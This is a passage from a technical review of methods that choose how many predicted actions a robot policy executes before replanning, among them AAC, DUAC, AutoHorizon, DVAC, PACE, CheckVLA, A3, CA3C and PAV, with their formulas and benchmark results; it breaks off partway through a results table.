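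More samples should give better entropy estimates. Success on LIBERO was 94.7% with 5 samples, 94.4% with 10, 95.0% with 20 and 95.5% with 40. Two settings with 2,000 trials each typically differ by 0.7 points by chance alone, so it is unclear from these results whether extra samples help.

AAC's clearest gains came on LIBERO-PRO, in tests that move the object the robot has to pick up. *RageVLA* (2026) determined from the released files that the levels of this test exist only for the Object suite and that each step of 0.1 moves the object's starting area by 7 cm. Liang and colleagues tested shifts of 14, 21 and 28 cm. With $\pi_{0.5}$, AAC raised success from 53.2% to 57.4% at 14 cm, from 29.9% to 35.3% at 21 cm, and from 9.5% to 11.8% at 28 cm. With GR00T N1.5, success rose from 11.3% to 17.9% at 14 cm and stayed below 1% at 21 and 28 cm. If each level had 500 trials (50 for each of ten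 tasks, as on standard LIBERO), the average gain for $\pi_{0.5}$ would be about 4 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.1. These gains are measured only against each policy's default. Most of the drop in success also remained, since $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in nearly 99% of trials when nothing has moved.

On the real arm, with a limit of 600 steps, AAC raised the number of successes in 20 trials from 14 to 18 for putting a banana in a basket, from 13 to 15 for pressing an emergency button, and from 13 to 16 for putting a toy in a drawer and closing it. The button demonstrations covered only the upper half of the table, and AAC did better when the button was just outside that area. Liang and colleagues also show one example in which the default policy drove the gripper into the tabletop and AAC stopped above it. All three comparisons were against the default $h$ of 16, so they can't separate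 the benefit of adapting $h$ from that of replanning more often.

When other groups reran AAC, they found small gains or none. *PACE* (2026) measured 59.1% for AAC and 57.8% for a fixed $h$ of 25 on another benchmark. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that AAC never beat the best fixed setting on a conveyor belt.

### Uncertainty from the flow around a single chunk

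AAC measures the spread of 20 chunks, but the robot executes only one of them, which is the first in the version that *PACE* reimplemented. The other 19 may follow a different route, and then their distance from the executed chunk is a poor indicator of whether that chunk will work. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026) therefore measure uncertainty around the executed chunk alone. They call their method DUAC, for Divergence-based Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Action Chunking.

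It works for policies that use flow matching. Partway through generation, at flow time $\tau$, the computer holds the mixture $A^\tau$ of noise and a future chunk. Different finished chunks $A$, combined with different noise, could have led to the same mixture. The covariance of those possible chunks measures how much is still undecided. Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, prove that the velocity network $v$ already contains this covariance:

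$$\operatorname{Cov}(A\mid A^\tau,o)=\frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\Big[I+(1-\tau)J\Big],\qquad J=\frac{\partial v}{\partial A^\tau}.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $J$ is the Jacobian, which lists how much each component of the predicted velocity changes per small change in each component of the mixture.

The network's best guess of the finished chunk is $A^\tau+(1-\tau)v$, the current mixture plus the remaining flow time multiplied by the predicted velocity. The square bracket in the formula is the derivative of that guess with respect to the mixture. If only one finished chunk is possible, a small push to the mixture doesn't change the guess, so the bracket and the covariance are both zero. Rao and colleagues describe this case geometrically, with all paths from noise running in straight lines to one point. If two chunks are still possible, pushing the mixture toward one of them moves the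 guess toward it, and the covariance is positive. The formula is exact for a perfectly trained network, but a real one can produce negative variances, and Lv and colleagues set negative totals to zero.

DUAC needs one number per action, so Ben-Ami and colleagues take the part of the matrix that belongs to action $i$ and add up its variances:

$$U_i=\frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\Big[D+(1-\tau)\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial a_i^\tau}\Big)\Big].$$

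$D$ is the number of components in an action, $a_i^\tau$ is action $i$ in the mixture, and the trace Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Calculating the full Jacobian would be slow, so Ben-Ami and colleagues multiply it by 40 random vectors of plus and minus ones and estimate the traces from the results. This requires only one generated chunk. They do it at $\tau=0.9$, when the chunk is almost fully generated, and then apply AAC's rule with $U_i$ in place of $E_i$, including the lower limit.

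DUAC therefore also responds only to the shape of the uncertainty, so a uniform increase in its score has no effect on $h$. This wastes information, because Ben-Ami and colleagues found that the score's level tracked how unfamiliar the scene was. When they moved objects by increasing distances, average uncertainty rose with each increase, at every flow time they checked, while success fell from 99.6% with nothing moved to 10.2% at 28 cm.

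The rule can choose opposite values of $h$ for the same sampled trajectories, because $U_i$ is a variance, whereas AAC's entropy is a logarithm. If the width of the cloud grows in proportion to the step number, the entropies give $h=1$, as above, but the variances grow with the square of the step number and give the longest possible $h$.

### Doubt within a trajectory and variety between strategies

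A standard result in statistics, the law of total covariance, connects the two measures:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A\mid o)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A\mid A^\tau,o)\big]}_{\text{doubt within a trajectory}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid A^\tau,o]\big)}_{\text{variety between trajectories}}.$$

AAC calculates its entropy from samples of the total on the left. DUAC estimates the uncertainty within the one trajectory the robot is about to follow.

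For the arm that can pass a post on either side, the sideways target is near −1 for one route and near +1 for the other, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. The standard deviation within each route is 0.1, and the variance over all samples is 1.01. At $\tau=0.9$ the mixture contains so little noise that the route can almost always be identified from it, and the variance that remains once the mixture is known is about 0.0055. The other 1.0045 comes from differences between trajectories. If the policy had learned only one route, AAC's measure would fall sharply, while DUAC's would hardly change.

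The boundary between the two parts depends on $\tau$. At $\tau=0.5$, many draws are still too noisy to show which route the robot will take, so some of the uncertainty about the route is counted as uncertainty within the trajectory. Ben-Ami and colleagues chose 0.9 because their score agrees best with AAC's entropy at that value, with correlations of 0.88 for whole chunks and 0.80 for the pattern across steps. The two methods therefore provide much the same information in most situations.

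The formula resembles the one that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but that formula compares the predictions of networks with different weights. Here both parts come from a single network, so the split doesn't isolate uncertainty due to unfamiliar situations.

Ben-Ami and colleagues tested the distinction on a LIBERO task in which the robot has to put two moka pots on a stove. It can start with either pot, so sampled chunks may move toward different pots even if each one is a good plan. During the first three chunks, AAC's entropy was far higher than on the other tasks in the Long suite, whereas DUAC's score was only slightly higher. Over 100 trials per method, AAC executed an average of 7.5 actions per chunk and queried the policy 58.0 times per trial. DUAC executed 8.8 actions per chunk and needed 49.5 queries, 14.7% fewer.

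Both methods succeeded in 75% of the trials, so the extra queries did no visible harm, although with 100 trials each, a true difference of up to 12 points in either direction would fit the data. DUAC's reduction in queries may come partly from using variances instead of logarithms, and not only from ignoring the choice of pot. It still made 9% fewer queries than AAC on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, where the robot moves one item into a basket and has no order to choose.

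On LIBERO-PRO, Ben-Ami and colleagues used the same publicly released $\pi_{0.5}$ as Liang and colleagues and shifted the object along one axis of the tabletop. The results table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $h=10$ | 89.8 | 54.7 | 34.0 | 10.2 | 47.2 |
| AAC | 90.1 | 57.8 | 36.3 | 10.6 | 48.7 |
| DUAC | 90.3 | 57.8 | 37.1 | 11.7 | 49.2 |

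DUAC leads AAC by half a point, but with 500 trials per level the interval would run from −2.0 to +3.0, so the two are indistinguishable here. The two-point lead over the fixed setting is at the edge of what chance would produce. It may also come simply from replanning slightly more often, since DUAC executed about 8.2 actions per query and AAC about 7.5. Testing a fixed $h$ of 7 or 8 would show whether adapting $h$ adds anything beyond that, but Ben-Ami and colleagues did not do so on these scenes.

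### Two very different costs for the same twenty samples

Ben-Ami and colleagues present speed as a main advantage of DUAC. On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, they measured 68 milliseconds for an ordinary query, 204 for DUAC, and 583 for AAC with 20 samples. Liang and colleagues report that extra samples add far less time in their own method. On an A800, one sample took 83 milliseconds, ten took 84.3, and twenty took 106. Each extra sample therefore added an average of about 27 milliseconds in Ben-Ami's tests and 1.2 in Liang's.

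A likely cause of this difference is how the code handles the camera images. All 20 samples share the same images and instruction, so a program can process these once and repeat only the action generation, as *PACE* did when it ran AAC on $\pi_{0.5}$. A program that repeats everything 20 times, or generates the samples one after another, will be much slower. The code and the policies both differ (GR00T N1.5 in one case, $\pi_{0.5}$ in the other), but the hardware can't explain the difference, since the A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with the same single-card computing speed. DUAC's 40 random vectors add 136 milliseconds to a query, nearly six times what Liang and colleagues measured for 19 extra samples, so its speed advantage may disappear against a well-optimized AAC.

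Query time doesn't affect the success rates in simulation, because the simulation pauses while the policy computes. A real arm that takes 20 commands a second would miss about four during a DUAC query and almost twelve during one with the slow version of AAC, unless it kept executing the old chunk. Over a LIBERO-PRO trial, which lasts about 11.5 seconds of simulated time, the queries take a total of 1.5 seconds with a fixed $h$ of 10, 5.7 seconds with DUAC and 17.8 seconds with AAC as Ben-Ami and colleagues ran it.

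## Which signals inside the policy can replace repeated sampling?

Every query produces attention weights, a series of half-finished chunks, and the planned path itself as by-products. Several methods from 2026 use these to choose $h$ from a single prediction, though they may save little time. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an A100, an ordinary query to $\pi_{0.5}$ took 266 milliseconds, compared with 296 for AAC's 20 samples and about 273 for two methods that use attention weights. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that batches of 6 to 10 chunks add only modest delay, even on the small computers that robots carry. The by-products are therefore mainly worth using if they predict trouble better than the spread of samples does.

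### Attention among the planned actions

VLAs such as $\pi_{0.5}$ are transformers, networks that process a list of tokens representing patches of the camera images, pieces of the instruction, and future actions, with one token for each action. In every layer, each token gathers information from the others in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoHorizon, which uses the weights among the action tokens.

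Wang and colleagues found that the actions in a chunk attend most strongly to the first and last actions. This attention stays high for the few steps nearest each end, then drops quickly and levels off. They suggest that the first action has the least accumulated error and anchors those that follow, so an action is reliable as long as its attention to the first remains high. This is an interpretation, because the mathematics of attention does not tie an attention weight to a probability of error.

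AutoHorizon averages the weights over all layers into a matrix $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is the share of action $i$'s attention that goes to action $j$, counting from zero. It then calculates the average position that each action attends to:

$$\mu_i=\max\Big(\sum_j j\,S_{ij},\ \max_{k<i}\mu_k\Big).$$

The outer maximum prevents this position from moving backward. AutoHorizon excludes the 10% of actions with the most diffuse attention, then finds the first remaining action at which $\mu$ rises by less than 0.3. It rounds $\mu$ down at that point and adds 1 to get $h$. If $\mu$ runs 1.2, 1.9, 2.5, 3.0, 3.2, the last rise is 0.2, so $h=4$.

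A second pass, running backward from the end of the chunk, gives another length. If the two lengths together cover the chunk, the robot executes all of it. In a chunk of ten actions with a forward length of 4, a backward length of 5 leaves $h$ at 4, but a backward length of 6 raises it to 10. A slight change in attention can therefore more than double $h$. Wang and colleagues report that full coverage is typical for short chunks.

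On LIBERO, with 3,000 trials per method, a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ with $H=50$ succeeded in 70.6% of trials when the robot executed whole chunks, 85.4% with a random $h$ for each chunk and 95.3% with AutoHorizon. The best fixed $h$ found for each suite gave 95.0%, so AutoHorizon matched a tuned setting without a search for $h$. It also outperformed a simple threshold on the spread of four samples.

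Wang and colleagues tested AutoHorizon on a real arm, with ten trials on each of three tasks, and scored how far the robot got through the task. AutoHorizon averaged 96%, compared with 92% for the best fixed $h$ on each task. At $h=5$ the robot often stalled, because the first few actions of each chunk were tiny, and on one task it scored zero. They show a real trial in which $h$ grew while the arm reached or carried and shrank while it grasped or placed, as evidence that attention tracks something useful. They did not compare the attention weights with the errors of the predicted actions.

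### Attention to the images

Xu and colleagues argue that attention among actions misses the main cause of drift, which is that the images become outdated. They use the weights from each action to the image and instruction tokens instead, known as cross-attention. $\pi_{0.5}$ has 968 such tokens, 768 for images and 200 for the instruction. If $p_{j,i}$ is the share of action $j$'s cross-attention that goes to token $i$, summed over layers and normalized, its entropy is

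$$E_j=-\sum_i p_{j,i}\ln p_{j,i}.$$

This entropy measures how widely one action's attention is spread, so unlike the action entropy in AAC, it needs no samples. It is zero if all the attention goes to one token and $\ln 968$, or 6.88, if it is spread evenly. It is generally low for the first actions and rises to a plateau for later ones.

Xu and colleagues average the entropy over five neighboring actions, then look for the first five averages in a row that exceed 95% of the maximum possible entropy and change by less than 0.01 per step on average. The 95% level corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 690 of the 968 tokens. The robot executes the actions up to the end of this five-step window, so $h$ is at least 6. If no window meets both conditions, the robot executes the whole chunk.

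The main test used ten tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with 300 trials per task. The method succeeded in 62.9% of trials, compared with 57.6% for AutoHorizon and 57.0% for AAC. The best of four fixed settings, $h=10$, reached 61.6%, and its difference from the new method could be due to chance. But the new method's average $h$ was 18, so it needed only slightly more than half as many queries per action as $h=10$. Fixed settings of 15 and 20 reached 58.0% and 53.8%. On a real two-armed robot, the method succeeded in 37 of 60 trials, compared with 33 for AutoHorizon, 31 for the best fixed $h$ and 11 for AAC, which made the robot pause between its short chunks.

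Xu and colleagues also checked whether the entropy predicts error. They ran the policy on demonstrations it had not seen in training and compared each predicted action with the recorded one. The quarter of actions with the highest entropy had 10.4 times the average squared error of the rest. Later actions tend to have both higher entropy and larger errors, so they removed the effect of position in the chunk. A weak correlation of 0.21 remained, which means that entropy accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation in error.

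This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' observation that, in the same model, all the actions in a chunk attended to the same image and instruction tokens with nearly equal weights. If the weights were identical across actions, the entropy would be constant within a chunk and could not indicate where to stop. Their attention maps may be too coarse to show a gradual spread, or differently trained copies of $\pi_{0.5}$ may behave differently.

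### The last steps of generation

DUAC estimates how the network's best guess of the finished chunk, $A^\tau+(1-\tau)v$, would respond to a small push. DVAC, which Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, introduced, measures how much the guess actually moves during the last five of ten generation steps. If $g_{s,i,d}$ is component $d$ of action $i$ in the guess at step $s$, and $\bar g_{i,d}$ is its average over those five steps, the score for action $i$ is

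$$V_i=\sum_d \frac{1}{5}\sum_s \big(g_{s,i,d}-\bar g_{i,d}\big)^2.$$

DVAC needs no extra runs of the network because the policy already calculates these velocities. The robot executes actions until one's score exceeds a threshold, set at the mean plus two standard deviations of all scores from the five most recent queries. Feng and colleagues chose a moving threshold because the typical size of $V_i$ differs from task to task. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot carries out five instructions in a row, the moving threshold did better than a fixed $h$, while every fixed threshold they tried did worse.

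DVAC's moving threshold also adapts to lasting trouble, so the robot shortens its chunks when the score rises but returns to long ones if the score stays high. Suppose every recent score was 1 and all scores now jump to 10. The robot cuts the first chunk after the jump to a single action. The high scores then make up a fifth of the stored values, which raises the mean to 2.8, the standard deviation to 3.6 and the threshold to 10. No score exceeds that threshold, so the robot executes the next chunk in full. The same happens if the scores jump to 100. Real scores vary, so the return to long chunks may take a few more queries.

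On LIBERO, with 400 trials per method, DVAC raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 94.75% with $h=5$ to 98.0%, and reduced the number of queries per trial from 32.6 to 18.6. But $h=5$ was a weak baseline. In the appendix, a fixed $h$ of 7 reaches 97.0% with 23.2 queries, four successful trials fewer than DVAC. The LIBERO comparison with AutoHorizon doesn't help rank the methods, because the AutoHorizon figures match those that Wang and colleagues published for a different policy, GR00T N1.5. On a real robot, DVAC succeeded in 65 of 90 trials, compared with 58 for $h=15$, and made about half as many queries.

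Feng and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness condition, a low score guarantees a small numerical error, meaning that the chunk produced in ten generation steps is close to the one that infinitely many steps would produce. An action can still be bad when this error is small, and Feng and colleagues describe the score as an empirical proxy, not calibrated uncertainty. In one of their failed trials, the score barely rose before a grasp, so the robot executed a long chunk and missed the object.

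The last steps may also be less informative than the middle ones. In *GeoAAC*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GR00T N1.5 to generate 32 chunks for each of 200 observations, then compared the spread of the chunks with changes in the predicted velocity during generation. These changes grew larger toward the end, but after the middle steps they correlated less with the spread. GeoAAC therefore gives the middle steps the most weight. DVAC partly avoids the problem because the guess moves by the change in velocity multiplied by the remaining flow time, which shrinks toward zero, so late changes count for less. However, DVAC still ignores the first half of the process.

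### Slow points in the planned path

*PACE* uses slowdowns in the planned motion to cut chunks, without estimating uncertainty. People who steer a robot tend to slow down before they grasp, release or align something, and a policy trained on their demonstrations plans similar slowdowns. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) similarly describes position steps that shrink as the gripper approaches its target, before the contact force rises.

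PACE calculates the planned speed at each step from the joint positions $q_j$ and the number of commands per second $f$, and smooths the result:

$$v_j=f\,\|q_{j+1}-q_j\|.$$

Each local minimum of the speed is a candidate for replanning. To exclude minor fluctuations, PACE requires the arm to have sped up clearly before slowing down. For a minimum at step $r$, it calculates

$$\Delta(r)=\min\big(m_r-v_1,\ m_r-v_r\big),$$

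where $m_r$ is the highest speed up to that step. The robot replans at the first minimum where $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, or executes the whole chunk if there is none. With two arms, the first arm to reach such a minimum sets $h$. The threshold comes from 50 demonstrations of the task. PACE calculates the same contrast for each stretch of motion between two slow points and takes the 5th percentile, so about 95% of the demonstrators' own slowdowns would count.

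For example, the speeds 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 have a minimum at the fifth step. Speed rises by 0.8 to the peak and then falls by 0.7, so $\Delta$ is 0.7, the smaller of the two. If a chunk instead starts at 0.9 and slows to 0.2, $\Delta=0$ because the speed never rose, and the robot continues through the slow point without taking a new observation. This should be uncommon as long as most chunks end at slow points, since the next chunk then starts slowly.

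The selection takes 0.06 milliseconds per query. PACE's main test covered all 50 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$ and 900 trials per task. PACE succeeded in 64.2% of trials, AAC in 59.1%, AutoHorizon in 59.0%, and $h=25$, the best of three fixed settings, in 57.8%. The 95% interval for PACE's lead over $h=25$ runs from 4.2 to 8.9 points. With a single threshold shared by all tasks, PACE still succeeded in 62.4% of trials. It also did better than a fixed $h$ equal to its own average on all six tasks used for that comparison.

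The advantage was smaller on LIBERO, where PACE with GR00T N1.7 reached 95.3%, compared with 94.9% for AutoHorizon and 94.5% for executing whole chunks. On three real tasks, PACE raised average success from 50.7% with whole chunks to 70.4%. Only one real task included shorter fixed settings. On that task, $h=5$ reached 87% and PACE 88%, which suggests that much of the gain came from taking new observations more often, though PACE needed 85% fewer queries than $h=5$.

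### Uncertainty or the phase of the task?

The table compares the four methods. The success rates come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Signal | Where the robot replans | Extra time per query | Success | Best fixed $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHorizon | Attention among actions | Where the focus of attention stops advancing | 7 ms | 95.3% | 95.0% (searched for each suite) |
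| *Knowing When to Stop* | Attention to images and instruction | After entropy levels off near its maximum | 6 ms | 62.9% | 61.6% (4 values tried) |
| DVAC | Movement of the late guesses | Before the first unusually high score | No extra network runs | 98.0% | 97.0% (10 values tried) |
| PACE | Planned speed | At the first clear slowdown | 0.06 ms | 64.2% | 57.8% (3 values tried) |

With all four methods, the robot tends to look again sooner around grasping and placing. Annotators marked the phase changes in 89 successful trials, such as the moment when reaching turns into grasping, without knowing where PACE's cuts were. About 80% of PACE's cuts fell within a tenth of a second of a marked change, compared with 42% to 46% for randomly placed cuts. Feng and colleagues had an AI model label each query in 40 trials as moving or operating (grasping, placing, pressing and similar actions). DVAC's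 $h$ was shorter during operation, with a correlation of about −0.27.

PACE therefore reproduces, using speed alone, the behavior that the other groups present as evidence for their signals. This doesn't prove that the other signals measure only phase. Uncertainty may well rise near contact too, since demonstrators differ in when they close the gripper and small errors matter more there. On familiar tasks, then, a signal that matches the phases could be measuring either the phase of the task or uncertainty.

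Unfamiliar scenes can help show whether a signal tracks the policy's uncertainty or only the stage of the task. If somebody moves a bowl to a place where no demonstrator put it, the arm still has to reach, grasp and carry, but the policy should be less certain throughout. When Ben-Ami and colleagues ran AutoHorizon on the LIBERO-PRO scenes with moved objects, it averaged 47.3%, against 47.2% for a fixed $h$ of 10, probably because AutoHorizon often executes all of a short chunk, as a fixed $h$ of 10 does. DVAC's threshold adapts if the score stays high, and PACE responds only if the planned speed changes. Of the four rules, only the one from Xu and colleagues has an absolute threshold on a measure of uncertainty, so it could shorten every chunk in a scene where attention stays diffuse, but they didn't test it on deliberately altered scenes.

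Two other papers give further reason to doubt that a signal from one network will detect unfamiliarity. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* correlated two uncertainty measures with how well the training data covered each task. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation was only 0.21 for the entropy of sampled chunks, but still 0.82 for disagreement between velocity fields, which is designed to capture epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested the same two measures as failure detectors. On a placing task, disagreement classified 78% of trials correctly and entropy 54%.

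In *ChunkTrust*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a generation signal and a motion signal within one system. The generation signal measures how the rapidly varying part of the predicted velocity changes during generation. The motion signal measures how uneven the speed is across the actions the robot has just executed and the planned actions that follow. On four difficult RoboTwin tasks, with 800 trials per version, success was 12.4% with a fixed $h$, 14.5% with the generation signal, 13.75% with the motion signal and 14.6% with both. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such results by about 1.7 points, so the experiment can't show whether using both signals is better than using either alone.

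Huang and colleagues also examined 1,600 trials with a fixed $h$. About 50% of trials failed when both signals were low, and 97% failed when both were high. The trials cover eight tasks, and the policy almost always fails some of them, so the signals may partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

Examples from *LM-X* (2026) suggest that a signal can track hesitation more closely than it tracks the phase of the task. This policy learns to predict both its actions and their variance. When the task was to put bread in a basket, the predicted variance stayed low during the approach, rose while the gripper wavered between its current position and a workable grasp, and fell once the gripper closed. In failed trials, these peaks recurred. Speed alone might not distinguish this wavering from a careful, confident grasp, because the arm may move slowly in both. However, the examples come from a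 few plotted trials, and the method requires a policy trained to predict variance, whereas the other four methods work with existing policies.

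## Can the robot decide by checking its predictions against what happens?

Nearly all the signals described so far are fixed when the policy predicts a chunk, so they cannot reflect anything that happens during the motion. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that carries an object and takes ten commands a second. The policy has predicted 50 actions, and at step 15 the object slips in the gripper. High confidence may have been justified at the time of the prediction, because the grip was secure then. But the policy receives no new image until step 50, three and a half seconds after the slip.

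CheckVLA adds a world model, a second network that predicts the next image features from the current observation and the planned actions. A program compares these predictions with the camera images throughout the motion. In the example, the mismatch grows after the slip and crosses an alarm threshold at step 20. The policy needs three steps to compute a new plan, so the robot switches to it at step 23 and skips the last 27 actions of the old one.

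Liu and colleagues also looked at simulated household tasks without staged disturbances. They sorted the trials by the policy's uncertainty at prediction time and by the risk score that CheckVLA calculates from the mismatch.

| Policy's uncertainty | Risk from mismatch | Share of trials | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% | 25.2% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% | 10.2% |
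| Low | High | 25% | 48% | 48.4% |
| High | High | 9% | 45% | 16.2% |

Nearly half of the failures happened in trials where the policy was confident and the images did not match the predictions. At a given level of risk, the policy's own uncertainty made little difference to the failure rate. The sample includes every failure but only a matched selection of successes, so these rates don't measure how often the robot fails overall.

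Part of CheckVLA's advantage comes from using newer images. In a test with staged disturbances, Liu and colleagues set every detector to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful trials. CheckVLA caught 77.9% of the disturbances in time for a repair, compared with 64.8% for disagreement among sampled chunks. Recalculating that disagreement after every new image raised its rate to 72.3%, which closed more than half of the gap but required 382 extra policy evaluations per trial. CheckVLA also benefits from giving its predictor the planned actions. A predictor that did not receive them caught only 48.6%, probably because it cannot distinguish a cup that the arm is moving from a cup that is slipping.

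### Checking a plan against the policy itself

*Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced A3 (Adaptive Action Acceptance), which needs no second network. The policy samples eight chunks, and A3 adds up the movements in each to get the gripper's path. It groups similar paths, picks the group that best combines size with tightness, and uses the most central path in that group as a draft. The policy then regenerates each draft action twice, once holding fixed the actions on which the samples agree more than they do on that one, and once holding fixed all the earlier actions. The robot executes the draft up to the first action that changes by more than a set tolerance.

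The tolerance is one standard deviation of that action component, taken from the values the policy uses to scale its actions. This is generous, and A3 accepted an average of 9.7 of the 10 actions in a chunk on LIBERO. The average $h$ fell to 8.9 when half of the image pixels were covered and to 6.3 when 60% were covered. Unlike AAC, A3 can respond to uncertainty that is equally high at every step, because its tolerance is fixed.

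On a real arm, A3 averaged 84.6% over four tasks, compared with 79.2% for $h=15$, the best of four fixed settings. A3 succeeded in 76 of 90 trials and the fixed setting in 72. The lead comes from hanging a mug on a hook, where A3 succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and the fixed setting in 7.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that A3 cannot detect a wrong prediction that stays the same under resampling and regeneration, because all its evidence comes from the policy. They suggest adding a world model to supply outside evidence.

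### Different actions, same outcome

A policy can be unsure which action to take even when its options lead to the same outcome, and it can be confident in an action whose outcome is uncertain. For example, a gripper can lift a mug from the left or the right, so two very different chunks can have the same result. Near contact, two almost identical chunks can have different results if one closes the gripper on the rim and the other closes it a few millimeters too high. *Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a method called CA3C (Consequence-Aware Adaptive Action Chunking), which compares the predicted outcomes of sampled chunks.

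The policy draws three chunks, and a world model that generates video features predicts the future for each. All three predictions start from the same random noise, so they differ mainly because the actions differ. Let $z_k^{(i)}$ be the predicted features for chunk $i$ at future step $k$, $\bar z_k$ their average over the $K=3$ chunks, and $z_0$ the features of the current image. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the disagreement at step $k$ is

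$$U_k=\frac{\sum_i\|z_k^{(i)}-\bar z_k\|^2}{\sum_i\|z_k^{(i)}-z_0\|^2}.$$

$U_k$ is the share of the predicted change that depends on which chunk the robot executes. For example, suppose the only feature is the height of a mug. If the mug rises by 4, 5 and 6 cm in the three futures, $U_k$ is 0.03. If it rises by 5 cm in two of them and stays on the table in the third, $U_k$ is 0.33.

CA3C smooths $U_k$ over neighboring steps, then fits it with a straight line and with a line that bends upward at some step. If the bent line fits better by enough to justify its extra parameters, the robot executes actions up to the bend. Otherwise it executes the longest prefix allowed, which was 10 actions in the experiments. The robot takes these actions from whichever of the three chunks has the predicted future closest to the average.

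Like AAC's rule, this one does not depend on the level of the curve. If the three futures disagree strongly at the first step and the disagreement then stays constant, a straight line fits perfectly, and the robot executes all 10 actions.

On 24 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed object layouts and robot starting positions, CA3C raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 88.1% with $h=5$ to 93.5%. Fixed settings of $h=8$ and $h=10$ both reached 92.9%, and with 240 trials for each, the 0.6-point difference could be chance. CA3C chose $h=10$ in about two thirds of its decisions, so much of its gain over $h=5$ may come from executing longer chunks. On a real two-armed robot, the policy succeeded in 72 of 100 trials with CA3C and 67 without it, a difference that could also be chance.

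### Scoring the predicted future

Predicted futures can also be similar because they all fail. If all three chunks close the gripper just short of the mug, an accurate world model predicts three misses, so CA3C finds no disagreement that would lead it to shorten the chunk. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the policy consistently generated a grasp and the prediction matched the later images, but the gripper still missed. The paper's method, PAV, therefore estimates whether the task can still succeed after the planned actions. For a chunk of 50 actions, it works as follows.

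1. The policy predicts the chunk as usual. PAV takes the features that the policy has already computed from the images and the instruction, adds the robot's state, and compresses everything to 128 numbers.
2. A small network divides the chunk into ten blocks of five actions. It predicts the 128 numbers after the first block, uses that prediction to predict the numbers after the second block, and so on.
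3. Another network turns each prediction into a score $q_j$ between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that success is still possible after block $j$, given that it was possible before.
4. PAV combines the first $k$ scores into

$$S_k=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}q_j\Big)^{1/\sqrt{k}}.$$

5. The robot executes blocks until the first $S_k$ below 0.9, and at least one block in any case. Then it takes a new image and the policy predicts again.

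Suppose the first four scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.80. The combined values are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.85, so the robot executes three blocks, or 15 actions. The exponent $1/\sqrt{k}$ softens the penalty on long prefixes. Without it, the product of many good scores would soon fall below 0.9. In a test without the exponent, PAV never chose more than 10 actions.

For LIBERO, Kim and colleagues collected 6,000 trials with randomly chosen values of $h$ and used 4,200 of them for training. The labels show only whether each trial succeeded, not which block caused a failure. Training raises all the scores in a successful trial but lowers only their product in a failed one, with an extra penalty that favors attributing most of the failure to a few blocks. The future predictor must also match the observed future better when given the executed actions than when given actions from another trial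 of the same task, which forces its predictions to depend on the actions.

The most impressive results come from a real arm. Kim and colleagues ran three tasks with 30 trials each, a limit of 500 actions and objects placed at random within a 50 by 50 cm square. Success rates are in percent.

| Method | Cube in tray | Stack cubes | Press button | Average | Replans per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
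| $h=5$ | 16.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 69.58 |
| $h=10$ | 66.7 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 36.54 |
| $h=30$ | 23.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 11.97 |
| $h=50$ | 26.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 6.91 |
| PAV | 80.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 12.87 |

PAV succeeded in 67 of 90 trials, compared with 37 for $h=10$, the best fixed setting overall, and replanned about a third as often. PAV's average $h$ was 30.2, but a fixed $h$ of 30, which replans at nearly the same rate, succeeded in only 36 trials. The gain therefore comes from when the robot replans rather than how often. Choosing the best fixed $h$ for each task in hindsight gives a success rate of 54.4%, compared with PAV's 74.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 34 points. However, PAV used 50 extra training trials per task that the fixed settings did not use.

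The simulated results are less clear. With $\pi_{0.5}$ and $H=50$ on LIBERO, PAV succeeded in 94.65% of trials, compared with 87.45% for $h=10$, but AutoHorizon reached 94.45% using only attention weights. PAV also depends heavily on the threshold of 0.9. During training, the target score for a block in a successful trial is 0.95. The second column of the next table gives the $h$ the formula produces if every block scores exactly 0.95. The other columns are measurements over 2,000 trials per threshold.

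| Threshold | $h$ if every $q_j=0.95$ | Measured average $h$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
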